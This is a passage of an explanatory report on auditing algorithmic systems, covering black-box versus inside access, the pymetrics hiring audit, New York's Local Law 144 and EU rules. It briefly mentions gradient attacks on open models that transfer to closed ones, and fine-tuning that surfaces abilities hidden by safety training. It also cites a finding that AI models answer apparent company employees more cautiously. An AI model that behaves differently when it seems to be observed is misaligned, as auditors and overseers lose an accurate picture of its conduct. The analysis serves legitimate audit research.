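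Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is too weak for a rigorous audit. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter and tends to miss rare failures. The auditor also can't examine the system's parts separately. If a chatbot refuses to rank candidates by race, the auditor can't tell from its answers whether the model declined or a separate filter blocked the request.

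An auditor with access to the weights can search for failures more systematically by calculating a gradient, which shows how strongly a small change in each part of an input would affect the output. For a hiring tool that scores 64 features, one gradient calculation estimates all 64 effects for a given applicant. An auditor limited to queries would need 65 of them, one for the original application and one for each altered feature. For a photograph with a million pixel values, that auditor would need about a million queries. Gradients are harder to use on text because words can't change by tiny amounts.

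Outsiders can sometimes gain this advantage by working on an openly available model. According to Casper and colleagues, some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading closed models of the time, came from gradient searches on an open model. The same inputs then worked on the closed ones.

Auditors with access to the weights can also fine-tune a model, which means giving it a short round of extra training. This can reveal abilities that safety training hid but did not remove. Training data and documentation can help auditors trace where a problem came from. Around 2017, for example, one formula behind Facebook's News Feed gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a like. Facebook's own data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but the public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower.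 Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the formula might have made the company reconsider it.

Some information is only in people's heads. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to staff.

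Most of these advantages concern rare failures, hidden abilities and causes. An auditor can measure how a name affects a score without inside access. However, Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still be biased in its reasoning. This matters if the vendor's claim is about that reasoning.

### Black-box access as a minimum

Cen and Alur compare four things an auditor might see: the training data, the training procedure, the model's structure without its weights, and the trained model itself. The first three aren't enough to show how the model behaves, because the same data and procedure can produce models that behave differently. Someone who had read every training example still wouldn't know whom the tool selects. Readers of X's published code are in a similar position, because it doesn't include the ranking weights.

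Cen and Alur treat the ability to query the trained model as the minimum for any audit, and what else the auditor needs depends on the claim. For New York City's hiring law, they doubt that an auditor needs more than query access if the auditor knows the makeup of the applicant pool, because the law concerns outcomes and not the process behind them. They accept that queries can't reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. They also see benefits in limited access, since it exposes fewer secrets and the same test works on any vendor's model, even after a redesign.

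A provider that recognises the auditor can give it special answers, so the claim that a black-box audit's results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice is too strong.

The two papers agree that the depth of access should depend on the purpose, and they differ mainly over the default. Casper and colleagues fear that black-box audits will become the norm and create false confidence in bad systems. They note that Google, lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, said there would always be better ways to check performance than reading source code.

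### Three claims about a hiring tool

| Claim | What outside testing establishes | What inside access adds | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rates are equal | The rates for the applications the auditor submits | The rates for real applicants, and the stage where a gap arises | The race of applicants who didn't state it |
| The tool doesn't use race, directly or by proxy | Whether a name or another chosen signal changes the score | Whether race is an input, and whether the model's internal values reveal it | Whether a feature linked to both race and job performance is a proxy |
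| The tool will stay fair for a new applicant pool | The rates for a simulated version of that pool | Who was in the vendor's test data, and how earlier pools fared | Who will apply |

Access to the tool's weights adds almost nothing to an audit of the first claim. The most useful inside evidence is the deployment record, which shows who applied for each job and whom the tool recommended.

Access to the model helps most with checking the second claim. If the tool uses a fixed list of features, the auditor can check whether race is on it. This doesn't work for a language model that reads the whole résumé, including the name. Casper and colleagues describe a test that could help, using the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to flatter users' politics. If a second program can't predict whether the user is liberal or conservative from the numbers the chatbot computes internally,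 the chatbot is unlikely to be doing this.

An auditor could run the same test for race, but the second program would probably succeed, since Gaebler and colleagues could predict race even from applications stripped of obvious signs of it. Success would show only that the information is present, so the auditor would then have to alter it and see whether the scores change. Even a complete account of the model can leave the claim unsettled. Suppose the tool marks down applicants with long commutes, who are more likely to quit and also more likely to be black. The auditor can measure how commute length relates to quitting and to race, but those measurements don't determine whether the employer may use it.

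The third claim is a forecast. An auditor with past records can give more weight to the past applicants who most resemble the expected pool, and recalculate the rates. The forecast will be wrong if the new applicants differ in some way the records don't capture.

An employer may be unable to give auditors a model's weights because another company built the model. Diakopoulos points out that auditors may then need access to both companies.

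### The pymetrics audit

The company pymetrics made claims of all these kinds about its hiring tool, and in summer 2020 four researchers at Northeastern University audited the tool with inside access. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues call their method a "cooperative audit" in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021).

Applicants to pymetrics' clients play 12 online games, which measure traits such as attitude to risk. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to recognise people who play like 50 to 100 of the client's best employees. It then tests the model on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 past players with equal proportions from each legally protected group. The company claimed it deployed a model only if every group's impact ratio in this test was at least 0.8.

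The contract limited the audit to this claim. The auditors agreed not to question the four-fifths rule or the choice of groups, and not to test combined groups such as black women. According to the paper, pymetrics was interested in testing these, but choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard outside the regulations could have led to legal disputes. The auditors also left out models customised for particular clients, the yearly retesting of models in use, and whether the games measure anything relevant to a job.

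The auditors spent a day with pymetrics staff and received internal manuals and eight of the files in which the company's data scientists build models. One file was a blank template, six came from finished client projects, and one came with all its data. The auditors worked on a virtual machine that pymetrics set up, so the code never left the company's control. They later watched an employee train and deploy a model.

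**Safeguards.** Pymetrics funded the audit through a grant to the university, paid in full before the company saw the findings. The auditors kept their tests secret and could publish bad results after giving the company 30 days to fix the problem. On his page *Algorithm Audits*, Wilson has published the contract, the budget and an agreement not to work for pymetrics' competitors. Wilson, Mislove and the other auditors also wrote a report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, without the company's involvement. At pymetrics' request, they removed a detailed description of how the company trains models from the report.

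The code calculated the impact ratio correctly and didn't use race or sex to train the models. The auditors then took the role of a dishonest client who supplies manipulated employee data, but they could not get a biased model past the test.

The auditors also found that nothing in the software prevented an employee from deploying the model without running the bias test, a weakness that queries could never have revealed. Pymetrics relied instead on a checklist of over 100 questions and a second reviewer, which the auditors considered reasonable protection. They concluded that pymetrics had passed, within the limits of the audit.

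The audit settled whether pymetrics used race directly, but not whether it used race by proxy. The auditors looked for obvious proxies, such as postcodes, and found none. But while studying how pymetrics fills in missing data, they found that 19 of the 64 game features differed significantly between men and women, and that 17.5% of the comparisons between racial groups also showed significant differences. Features like these could carry information about race without anyone intending it.

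The audit is easiest to criticise for its narrow scope. Wilson told HR Brew, in *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022), that he had not tested the tool's validity. A tool that recommended people by coin toss would also satisfy the four-fifths rule. The auditors also relied on the company's good faith, since pymetrics chose the sample files, five of them at random. Four of the published paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, although the paper states that they did not alter the methods or results.

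### What the deployment records showed

The auditors' largest doubt was about the bias group, because they couldn't check whether the past players in it resembled the people who would apply for a particular job.

Later evidence suggests the doubt was justified. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses pymetrics' records of 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions, from December 2018 to December 2022. Across all positions, the tool recommended 52.5% of black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The researchers then looked at each position separately, leaving out those where too few applicants had stated their race. Of the 772 positions they could assess for black applicants, 10.6% had a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant gap, after correction for multiple testing. About a quarter of all black applicants' applications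 went to these positions.

The gaps in the later study don't show that the 2020 audit made a mistake. The auditors had checked a test on a balanced reference group, while the later study counted real applicants. Differences between the two groups could explain the gaps, but the study didn't establish the cause. Some of the positions may also have used customised models.

Pymetrics instructed staff in its own guide to test each position and location separately, and said it replaced models that failed after deployment. The audit excluded that retesting, so its findings don't show why so many positions had gaps. About 60% of applicants hadn't stated their race, which adds uncertainty.

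An auditor with full access to every model's weights would not have found these gaps without also knowing who applied.

### The trade between access and independence

A company that opens its files to auditors can set conditions, as pymetrics did on the audit's scope and on redaction. Researchers who study Facebook by buying adverts don't need the company's agreement, but they can't find out why the platform delivers an advert as it does.

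Working closely with a company's staff may also make an auditor reluctant to criticise them. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams, and the right to publish. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, told Krywko that this was a recipe for "cultural capture". Chiodo agreed that evaluators who socialise with the staff will find it harder to criticise the company.

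Amodei would let Anthropic redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks that reserving any right to redact defeats the purpose of an audit. The pymetrics audit suggests otherwise, because its redactions removed a description of the training method but no results. Who decides what to redact matters more, because if the company alone judges what is proprietary, outsiders can't tell whether it has removed a finding just for being unfavourable.

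Vendors can give researchers access with few conditions. Bommasani and colleagues had the records of every application, and under their agreement pymetrics could not edit, restrict or veto the research. But pymetrics shared the data voluntarily, and the researchers worry that their results will discourage other vendors from doing the same. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's (2026) request for comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*.

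The burden of proof also affects how much companies share. Cen and Alur note that if auditors presume a tool is fair until the evidence shows otherwise, the company has a reason to hand over as little as possible. It has a reason to hand over more if it must prove fairness itself. Legal rights to data would make auditors less dependent on the company's incentives.

### Protecting secrets

Casper and colleagues describe several ways to give auditors more access without letting a model leak. The simplest is a secure room at the company, where auditors can examine everything but can't take anything away. Nuclear inspection already works through site visits, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. The pymetrics audit used a remote version of the secure room, a virtual machine.

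A research interface goes further by letting auditors run their own analyses on the weights without copying them. Its designers have to be careful about what it returns, because an outsider with enough answers could rebuild the model. For example, a weight in a neural network multiplies an incoming value, so if the interface shows that the incoming value is 2 and the product is 0.6, the weight must be 0.3. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a process for settling disputes when a company objects to a particular request.

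Auditors can also develop their tests on a mock model with mock data, then send the tests to the company to run on the real model and data. Bommasani and colleagues used a similar arrangement. They asked pymetrics to score 1,000 randomly chosen applicants with 495 of its models, and received results for 939 applicants. At least 52 models would have recommended each of these applicants, so none would have been rejected by every model. The researchers learned this without having the models, but they had to trust pymetrics to run the right ones. Verification queries or cryptographic proofs could reduce the need for this trust.

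Auditors' access has widened since January 2024, when Casper and colleagues knew of no external audit of a leading proprietary model that used more than queries and limited documentation. In hiring, BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025) for the successor to pymetrics' tool covers governance and risk assessment as well as impact ratios. But the widest access described here depended on a company's consent, and Anthropic's offer was still a proposal in September 2026.

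Auditors who work inside a company still need to test from outside. In August 2026 the research group Transluce reported that leading models behave differently depending on who they seem to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously. An auditor working through a staff account should therefore repeat the main tests through an ordinary customer's account.

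## Legal duties, legal risks and the auditor's independence

Vendors can withdraw access to records they have shared voluntarily, so some legislators have made audits compulsory. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require independent bias audits of commercial algorithms. Researchers have since collected the published audits and interviewed the auditors, and state officials have checked how the city enforces the law.

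### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to score, classify or recommend people, if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion in hiring or promotion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

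*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) points out that the law can therefore cover a piece of software at one employer but not at another. Suppose two employers buy the same tool and each gives its score a weight of 40%. The first splits the other 60% equally between an interview and a work sample, so the score has the most weight and the law applies. The second gives the interview all 60%, so the interview outweighs the score and the law doesn't apply.

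Most employers lease their tools, but the duty falls on the employer because the city has no authority over software companies based elsewhere. An auditor with no financial stake in the employer or the tool must have tested the tool within the past year. The employer must post a summary on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it.

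The auditor calculates impact ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, and may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) object in *Local Law 144* that this measure can miss bias. They work for Holistic AI, which sells such audits, but their objection is sound. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the ratio is 1. If the 20 highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those 20, it will interview no women.

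The law sets no minimum ratio, so the city cannot fine an employer for publishing a ratio of 0.5 and continuing to use the tool, although that employer could still face a claim under ordinary discrimination law. The city can fine an employer that skips the audit. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but the law doesn't specify whether a violation means a tool, an applicant or a job advert.

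### Searching for the audits

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had posted both. The employers came mainly from a list of those that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for other parts of the job market.

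The 95% of employers without a posted audit did not necessarily break the law. An employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, or may have decided that its tool is exempt. It may also still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit that it chose not to publish or posted where nobody could find it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which researchers can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the rest are breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them, which nobody outside those companies can check.

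*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports that a team from the American Civil Liberties Union and several universities had found 116 audits in 44 reports by November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching. The team found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, while an industry report had found that over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may be exempt, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure evasion. The team found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, though some employers may have stopped using the tool.

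### What the published audits contain

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in Wright and colleagues' collection were below 0.8. In Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because one audit can report 20 or more ratios. If 2.3% of ratios are low and the low ones are spread at random, about 37% of audits with 20 ratios will contain at least one low ratio.

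Both collections probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are. A low ratio can help a rejected applicant sue, and a discrimination case can cost more than the fine for not posting an audit, which Wright and colleagues put at no more than $547,500 a year. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Some also thought that many, if not most, tools on the market would fail the four-fifths test. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Its reasons are unknown, and it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

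Missing data adds to the uncertainty, since 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects half of all white applicants and 45 of the 100 applicants known to be black, so the ratio of the black selection rate to the white rate is 0.90. Another 50 applicants did not state their race. If all 50 were black and the tool rejected them, the black selection rate would be 30% (45 of 150) and the ratio would be 0.60. If all 50 were black and the tool selected them, the ratio would be 1.27.

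Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation wherever an audit gave the number of missing applicants. In the worst case, where all the missing applicants belong to the group in question, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants instead had the same demographic mix as the others, 28% could have been.

Some audits reveal almost nothing about the tool. The law allows auditors to use "test data" when there are too few real applicants, and they did so in 16% of the reports. In one, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so an employer can post an audit that includes very little of its own data. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington about tools from the vendor HireVue appeared to share some results. 54% of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which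 is impossible if the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate, as the law requires.

### The auditors' account

Between July 2023 and January 2024, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts for *Auditing Work*. Many liked the law's aims but said its definition of a covered tool let employers exempt themselves. In public comments on the draft rules, civil society groups had repeatedly asked the city to drop the words "substantially assist", but the city kept them, as industry had asked.

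Getting data was the main practical obstacle. The law binds the employer, but the vendor often holds the records, and confidentiality agreements between the two sometimes blocked the auditor's access. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor, and also said the guidance on choosing data was so loose that a dishonest auditor could easily pick rows that gave excellent results.

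Some clients had no demographic data. The city forbids auditors to infer race or sex, but interviewees reported that some auditors inferred them from applicants' names. One client assumed that half its applicants were women because women make up about half the US population.

### Enforcement in New York

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department. That department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

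Wright and colleagues had believed that the department could act only on complaints. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the Comptroller concluded the law allows the department to look for violations itself. Their employer, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. They report that the department saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it refused to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all of the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

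WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement at the FTC, a larger budget and a new data analysis division. The law firm lists algorithmic decisions among the department's early priorities, along with pricing and subscriptions, and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* also orders research into how such tools affect employees. Despite these changes, an employer can still decide that its own tool is exempt.

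### The EU's Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires every online platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit each year. The auditor judges whether the platform has met a long list of duties, such as keeping an archive of adverts and assessing the risks that its systems pose to fundamental rights, including non-discrimination. The Act has no numerical test of fairness, unlike Local Law 144, which requires the auditor to calculate a prescribed ratio.

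For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The platform then has a month to state what it will change or explain why it won't. It must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, but may remove confidential material.

Platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024, most of them written by large accounting and consulting firms. Many included negative conclusions, so auditors do sometimes criticise the platforms that pay them. But an overall negative opinion doesn't distinguish a platform that missed a deadline from one that ignored a serious risk. Solarova and colleagues also argue that nobody can establish compliance from documents and managers' statements alone, because recommendation systems keep changing and auditors have to test how they behave.

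Article 40 gives outside researchers two routes to data. One covers publicly accessible posts, and Bekavac and Mayer's tests of TikTok and Instagram showed how incomplete the results can be. The other, which opened in October 2025, covers non-public data. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks the project's independence, funding and data security. The project must study risks to society in the EU or the measures platforms take against them. The platform can object within 15 days on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets, and the regulator then decides.

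In October 2025 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data. That December it issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X, over the platform's paid checkmarks, advert archive and treatment of researchers, including terms of service that banned even eligible researchers from scraping public data. The Commission has therefore punished a platform partly for obstructing outside scrutiny, and New York's law provides no way to do this.

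### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act treats systems for hiring, credit scoring, education and public benefits, among others, as high-risk. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, examine its training and test data for bias, keep documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and reach a suitable level of accuracy. The provider must also assess whether the system meets these requirements before putting it on the market.

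For most of the listed uses, including hiring, the provider carries out this assessment itself. An outside body must assess some biometric systems unless the provider has followed official standards. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the existing product checks, which often involve an outside body. Regulators can demand the documentation later and, under stricter conditions, the source code. The Act doesn't require a yearly independent audit or the publication of impact ratios, so a vendor's declaration of conformity is closer to an internal test than to an external audit.

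An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

### State laws and federal proposals in the United States

US discrimination law applies to hiring tools, though it doesn't mention audits. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argues that the Civil Rights Act already sets the right test for any screening device, which is whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows chaired the federal agency that enforces the act in employment, and wrote while the Trump administration was attacking the rule against unjustified disparate impact. New York State has its own version of the rule. According to Schwartz & Perry's *Key New York Employment Law Changes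 Workers Need*, once a worker shows that a practice disproportionately affects a protected group, the employer must show that it is job-related and necessary and that no less discriminatory alternative exists. A posted impact ratio could serve as evidence in such a case.

Other states have fairness rules that don't require independent audits. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect. California's employment regulations make an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim. Colorado has a law against bias in insurers' algorithms, but Groves and colleagues note that it doesn't require an independent auditor.

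Most audit proposals of 2026 instead concern catastrophic risks from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems.

| Measure | Status | What it involves | Does it reach fairness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in 2026 | Yearly independent audits of frontier developers | No, it concerns catastrophic risk |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted in 2026 | Standards for assessors and a state register of AI auditors | Possibly, depending on the standards |
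| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted in 2026 | A study of how to license AI auditors | Possibly, depending on the law that follows |
| Great American AI Act | Federal draft, June 2026 | Audits of frontier developers by licensed organisations | Its audit rules concern catastrophic risk |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal text, July 2026 | A framework for managing catastrophic risk | No |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Federal bill, March 2026 | Public information about how companies train large models | It concerns disclosure, not outcomes |

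The state entries follow the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, whose publisher advised lawmakers on the bills. Under the Great American AI Act, a federal official would license and oversee the auditing organisations, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines the required framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, so the framework would not cover an unfair hiring tool. The transparency bill would apply to companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026). The bill could give auditors more statements to check.

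The federal draft could affect fairness law indirectly. ML Strategies reports that it would, for three years, override any state law "specifically regulating the development of" an AI model. Local Law 144 would probably survive because it regulates employers' use of tools, but a state that required developers to test their models for bias might have to suspend that rule.

### Risks for auditors who work without permission

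An auditor who has no agreement with the company gets little protection from these laws. Platforms' terms of service are contracts, and they usually forbid the fake accounts and automated data collection that sock-puppet and scraping audits rely on. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law from 1986, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. If breaking a website's terms counted as exceeding authorised access, an auditor who tested a site with invented job seekers could be prosecuted.

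Sandvig, Karahalios, Mislove and Wilson went to court in 2016 over the legal risks of auditing. Mislove and Wilson, who later audited pymetrics, planned to create fictitious accounts on hiring websites to test for discrimination. The main rulings since then have mostly favoured researchers.

| Case | Ruling | Consequence for auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Sandvig v. Barr (2020) | Breaking a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the Act | Fake accounts alone should not lead to prosecution, though other courts need not follow this ruling |
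| Van Buren v. United States (2021) | Someone entitled to see data does not break the Act by misusing it | The Act is narrower, but the Supreme Court left open whether written terms can put data off limits |
| hiQ v. LinkedIn (2022) | Scraping public profiles probably doesn't break the Act, but hiQ broke its contract | A scraper may commit no crime and still lose a lawsuit |
| Meta v. Bright Data (2024) | Meta's terms did not forbid scraping public data while logged out | Scraping without an account is safer than using one |
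| X v. Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) | The judge dismissed the suit and found that X wanted to punish its critics | A weak suit can fail, but the critic still has to defend it |

An auditor who keeps accessing a system after the company has sent a formal demand to stop and blocked access has a much weaker legal position. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that the company Power Ventures broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to use Facebook after Facebook had taken both steps.

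A platform can stop an audit without suing anyone. In 2021 Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political adverts from volunteers' browsers. It cited a privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, which replied that the agreement didn't require the closures.

Safe-harbour proposals would protect researchers who follow agreed rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks AI companies to promise not to sue over good-faith research or suspend the accounts used for it. Such a promise requires little of a company, but the company can withdraw it and may also want to decide whose research counts as good faith. The paper therefore suggests letting an independent body choose the researchers. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill first introduced in Congress in 2022, would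 give some legal protection to research on social media. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research, but it is unclear whether this covers tests for racial bias.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Auditors with a contract have access and legal protection, but they depend on the client. Under Local Law 144, the employer picks the auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else next year. Meta likewise proposed and paid the reviewer of its housing adverts. An auditor who reports bad results may lose the client, even if the client never threatens to leave.

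Supporters of AI auditing often compare it with financial auditing, where the client also pays. The Transparency Coalition points to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books and collapsed after the fraud came out. The threat of ruin gives an accountant a reason to be honest. But the threat works only if someone eventually discovers the error, and an unfair hiring tool rarely causes a bankruptcy that would expose it. The federal draft would weaken the threat further by giving auditing organisations a liability shield, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

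Financial auditors also work under rules that AI auditors mostly lack. After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred them from selling certain other services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect their work. Several of Groves and colleagues' interviewees combined audits with advice, and two found that wider advice on responsible AI paid better than the audit. Some employers had used another department of their own company as the "independent" auditor.

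The Digital Services Act has stricter independence rules. An auditor may not sell the platform related services in the year before or the year after the audit, and may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, but the platform still chooses the auditor.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that changing who chooses and pays auditors would make audits more accurate. Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied factories that had to hire pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of these factories, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team recheck some readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much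 of the improvement came from the change in payment alone.

A city could fairly easily copy this design for hiring tools. Employers would pay into a fund, the city would assign auditors, and a second auditor would recalculate some impact ratios from the original records. The Comptroller's review was a crude second check, and it found far more problems than the first.

### Accreditation

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, recommended formally evaluating auditors and possibly accrediting them. It also recommended disclosing auditors' main findings and giving a role to the people most likely to be harmed. Most of the recent proposals focus on auditors' credentials. According to the Transparency Coalition, California's AB 1405 bars anyone who isn't on the state register from offering or conducting an AI audit.

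Much of the pressure for accreditation comes from firms that expect to qualify for it. On 29 September 2026 the White House published an accord in which large AI companies committed to outside assessments. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't specify who may carry them out, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, but Desai's criticism is still correct, since two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality.

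*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by practising auditors, takes its method from financial auditing. The auditor compares evidence with written criteria, which for Local Law 144 include the company's governance and risk assessment as well as its impact ratios. Broader audits bring auditors more work, but the published audits show that impact ratios alone can miss a great deal.

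Accreditation might have stopped an auditor from generating scores at random. It can't force an employer that considers itself exempt to order an audit, or a vendor to give the auditor data. It could also do harm if lawmakers define "audit" too broadly. *Gender Shades* and ProPublica's investigation were produced without a licence, and a rule requiring one would have protected the companies they examined. Limiting accreditation to audits required by law would avoid this problem.

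Private certification carries a similar risk when it comes with legal benefits. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes a campaign by the non-profit Fathom for state laws under which companies that prove they meet safety standards would gain some immunity from lawsuits. If the assessor made a mistake, people harmed by the system could lose a legal claim.

### Do audits only legitimise?

Critics argue that compulsory audits make companies look accountable while their systems stay the same. Some of the New York audits fit this description. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the published version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor gave passes even when most applicants' demographic data was missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone.

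The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body whose staff led the interview study, concluded that the law "resoundingly failed" to create an auditing system that made hiring fairer. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), CDT, a US digital rights group, says the law is too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much and warns that badly designed assessment can protect companies more than people.

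Auditors reply that a first attempt was bound to be poor, and that it got clients to document their systems and discuss bias for the first time. One said some clients shared little data until early results showed a problem, then provided everything. These auditors have an interest in the law's survival, and none of this shows that a tool became fairer. A better reply is that the critics' evidence comes from the audits. Gerchick and colleagues could calculate how much missing data mattered only because the law requires auditors to report the number of missing applicants.

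The companies named in *Gender Shades* improved their products although no law required an audit. Their critics chose the test and published the bad results, and a New York employer does not have to allow either. This suggests that the problem lies more in letting the audited company decide whether an audit takes place and whether anyone sees it than in auditing itself.

Nobody knows whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination, because there is no record of how the tools treated applicants before July 2023 and some audits are unpublished. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the regulator, which would keep a permanent public archive. The archive would still omit employers that consider themselves exempt. If they had to file a signed explanation instead of an audit, the city could at least check their reasons.
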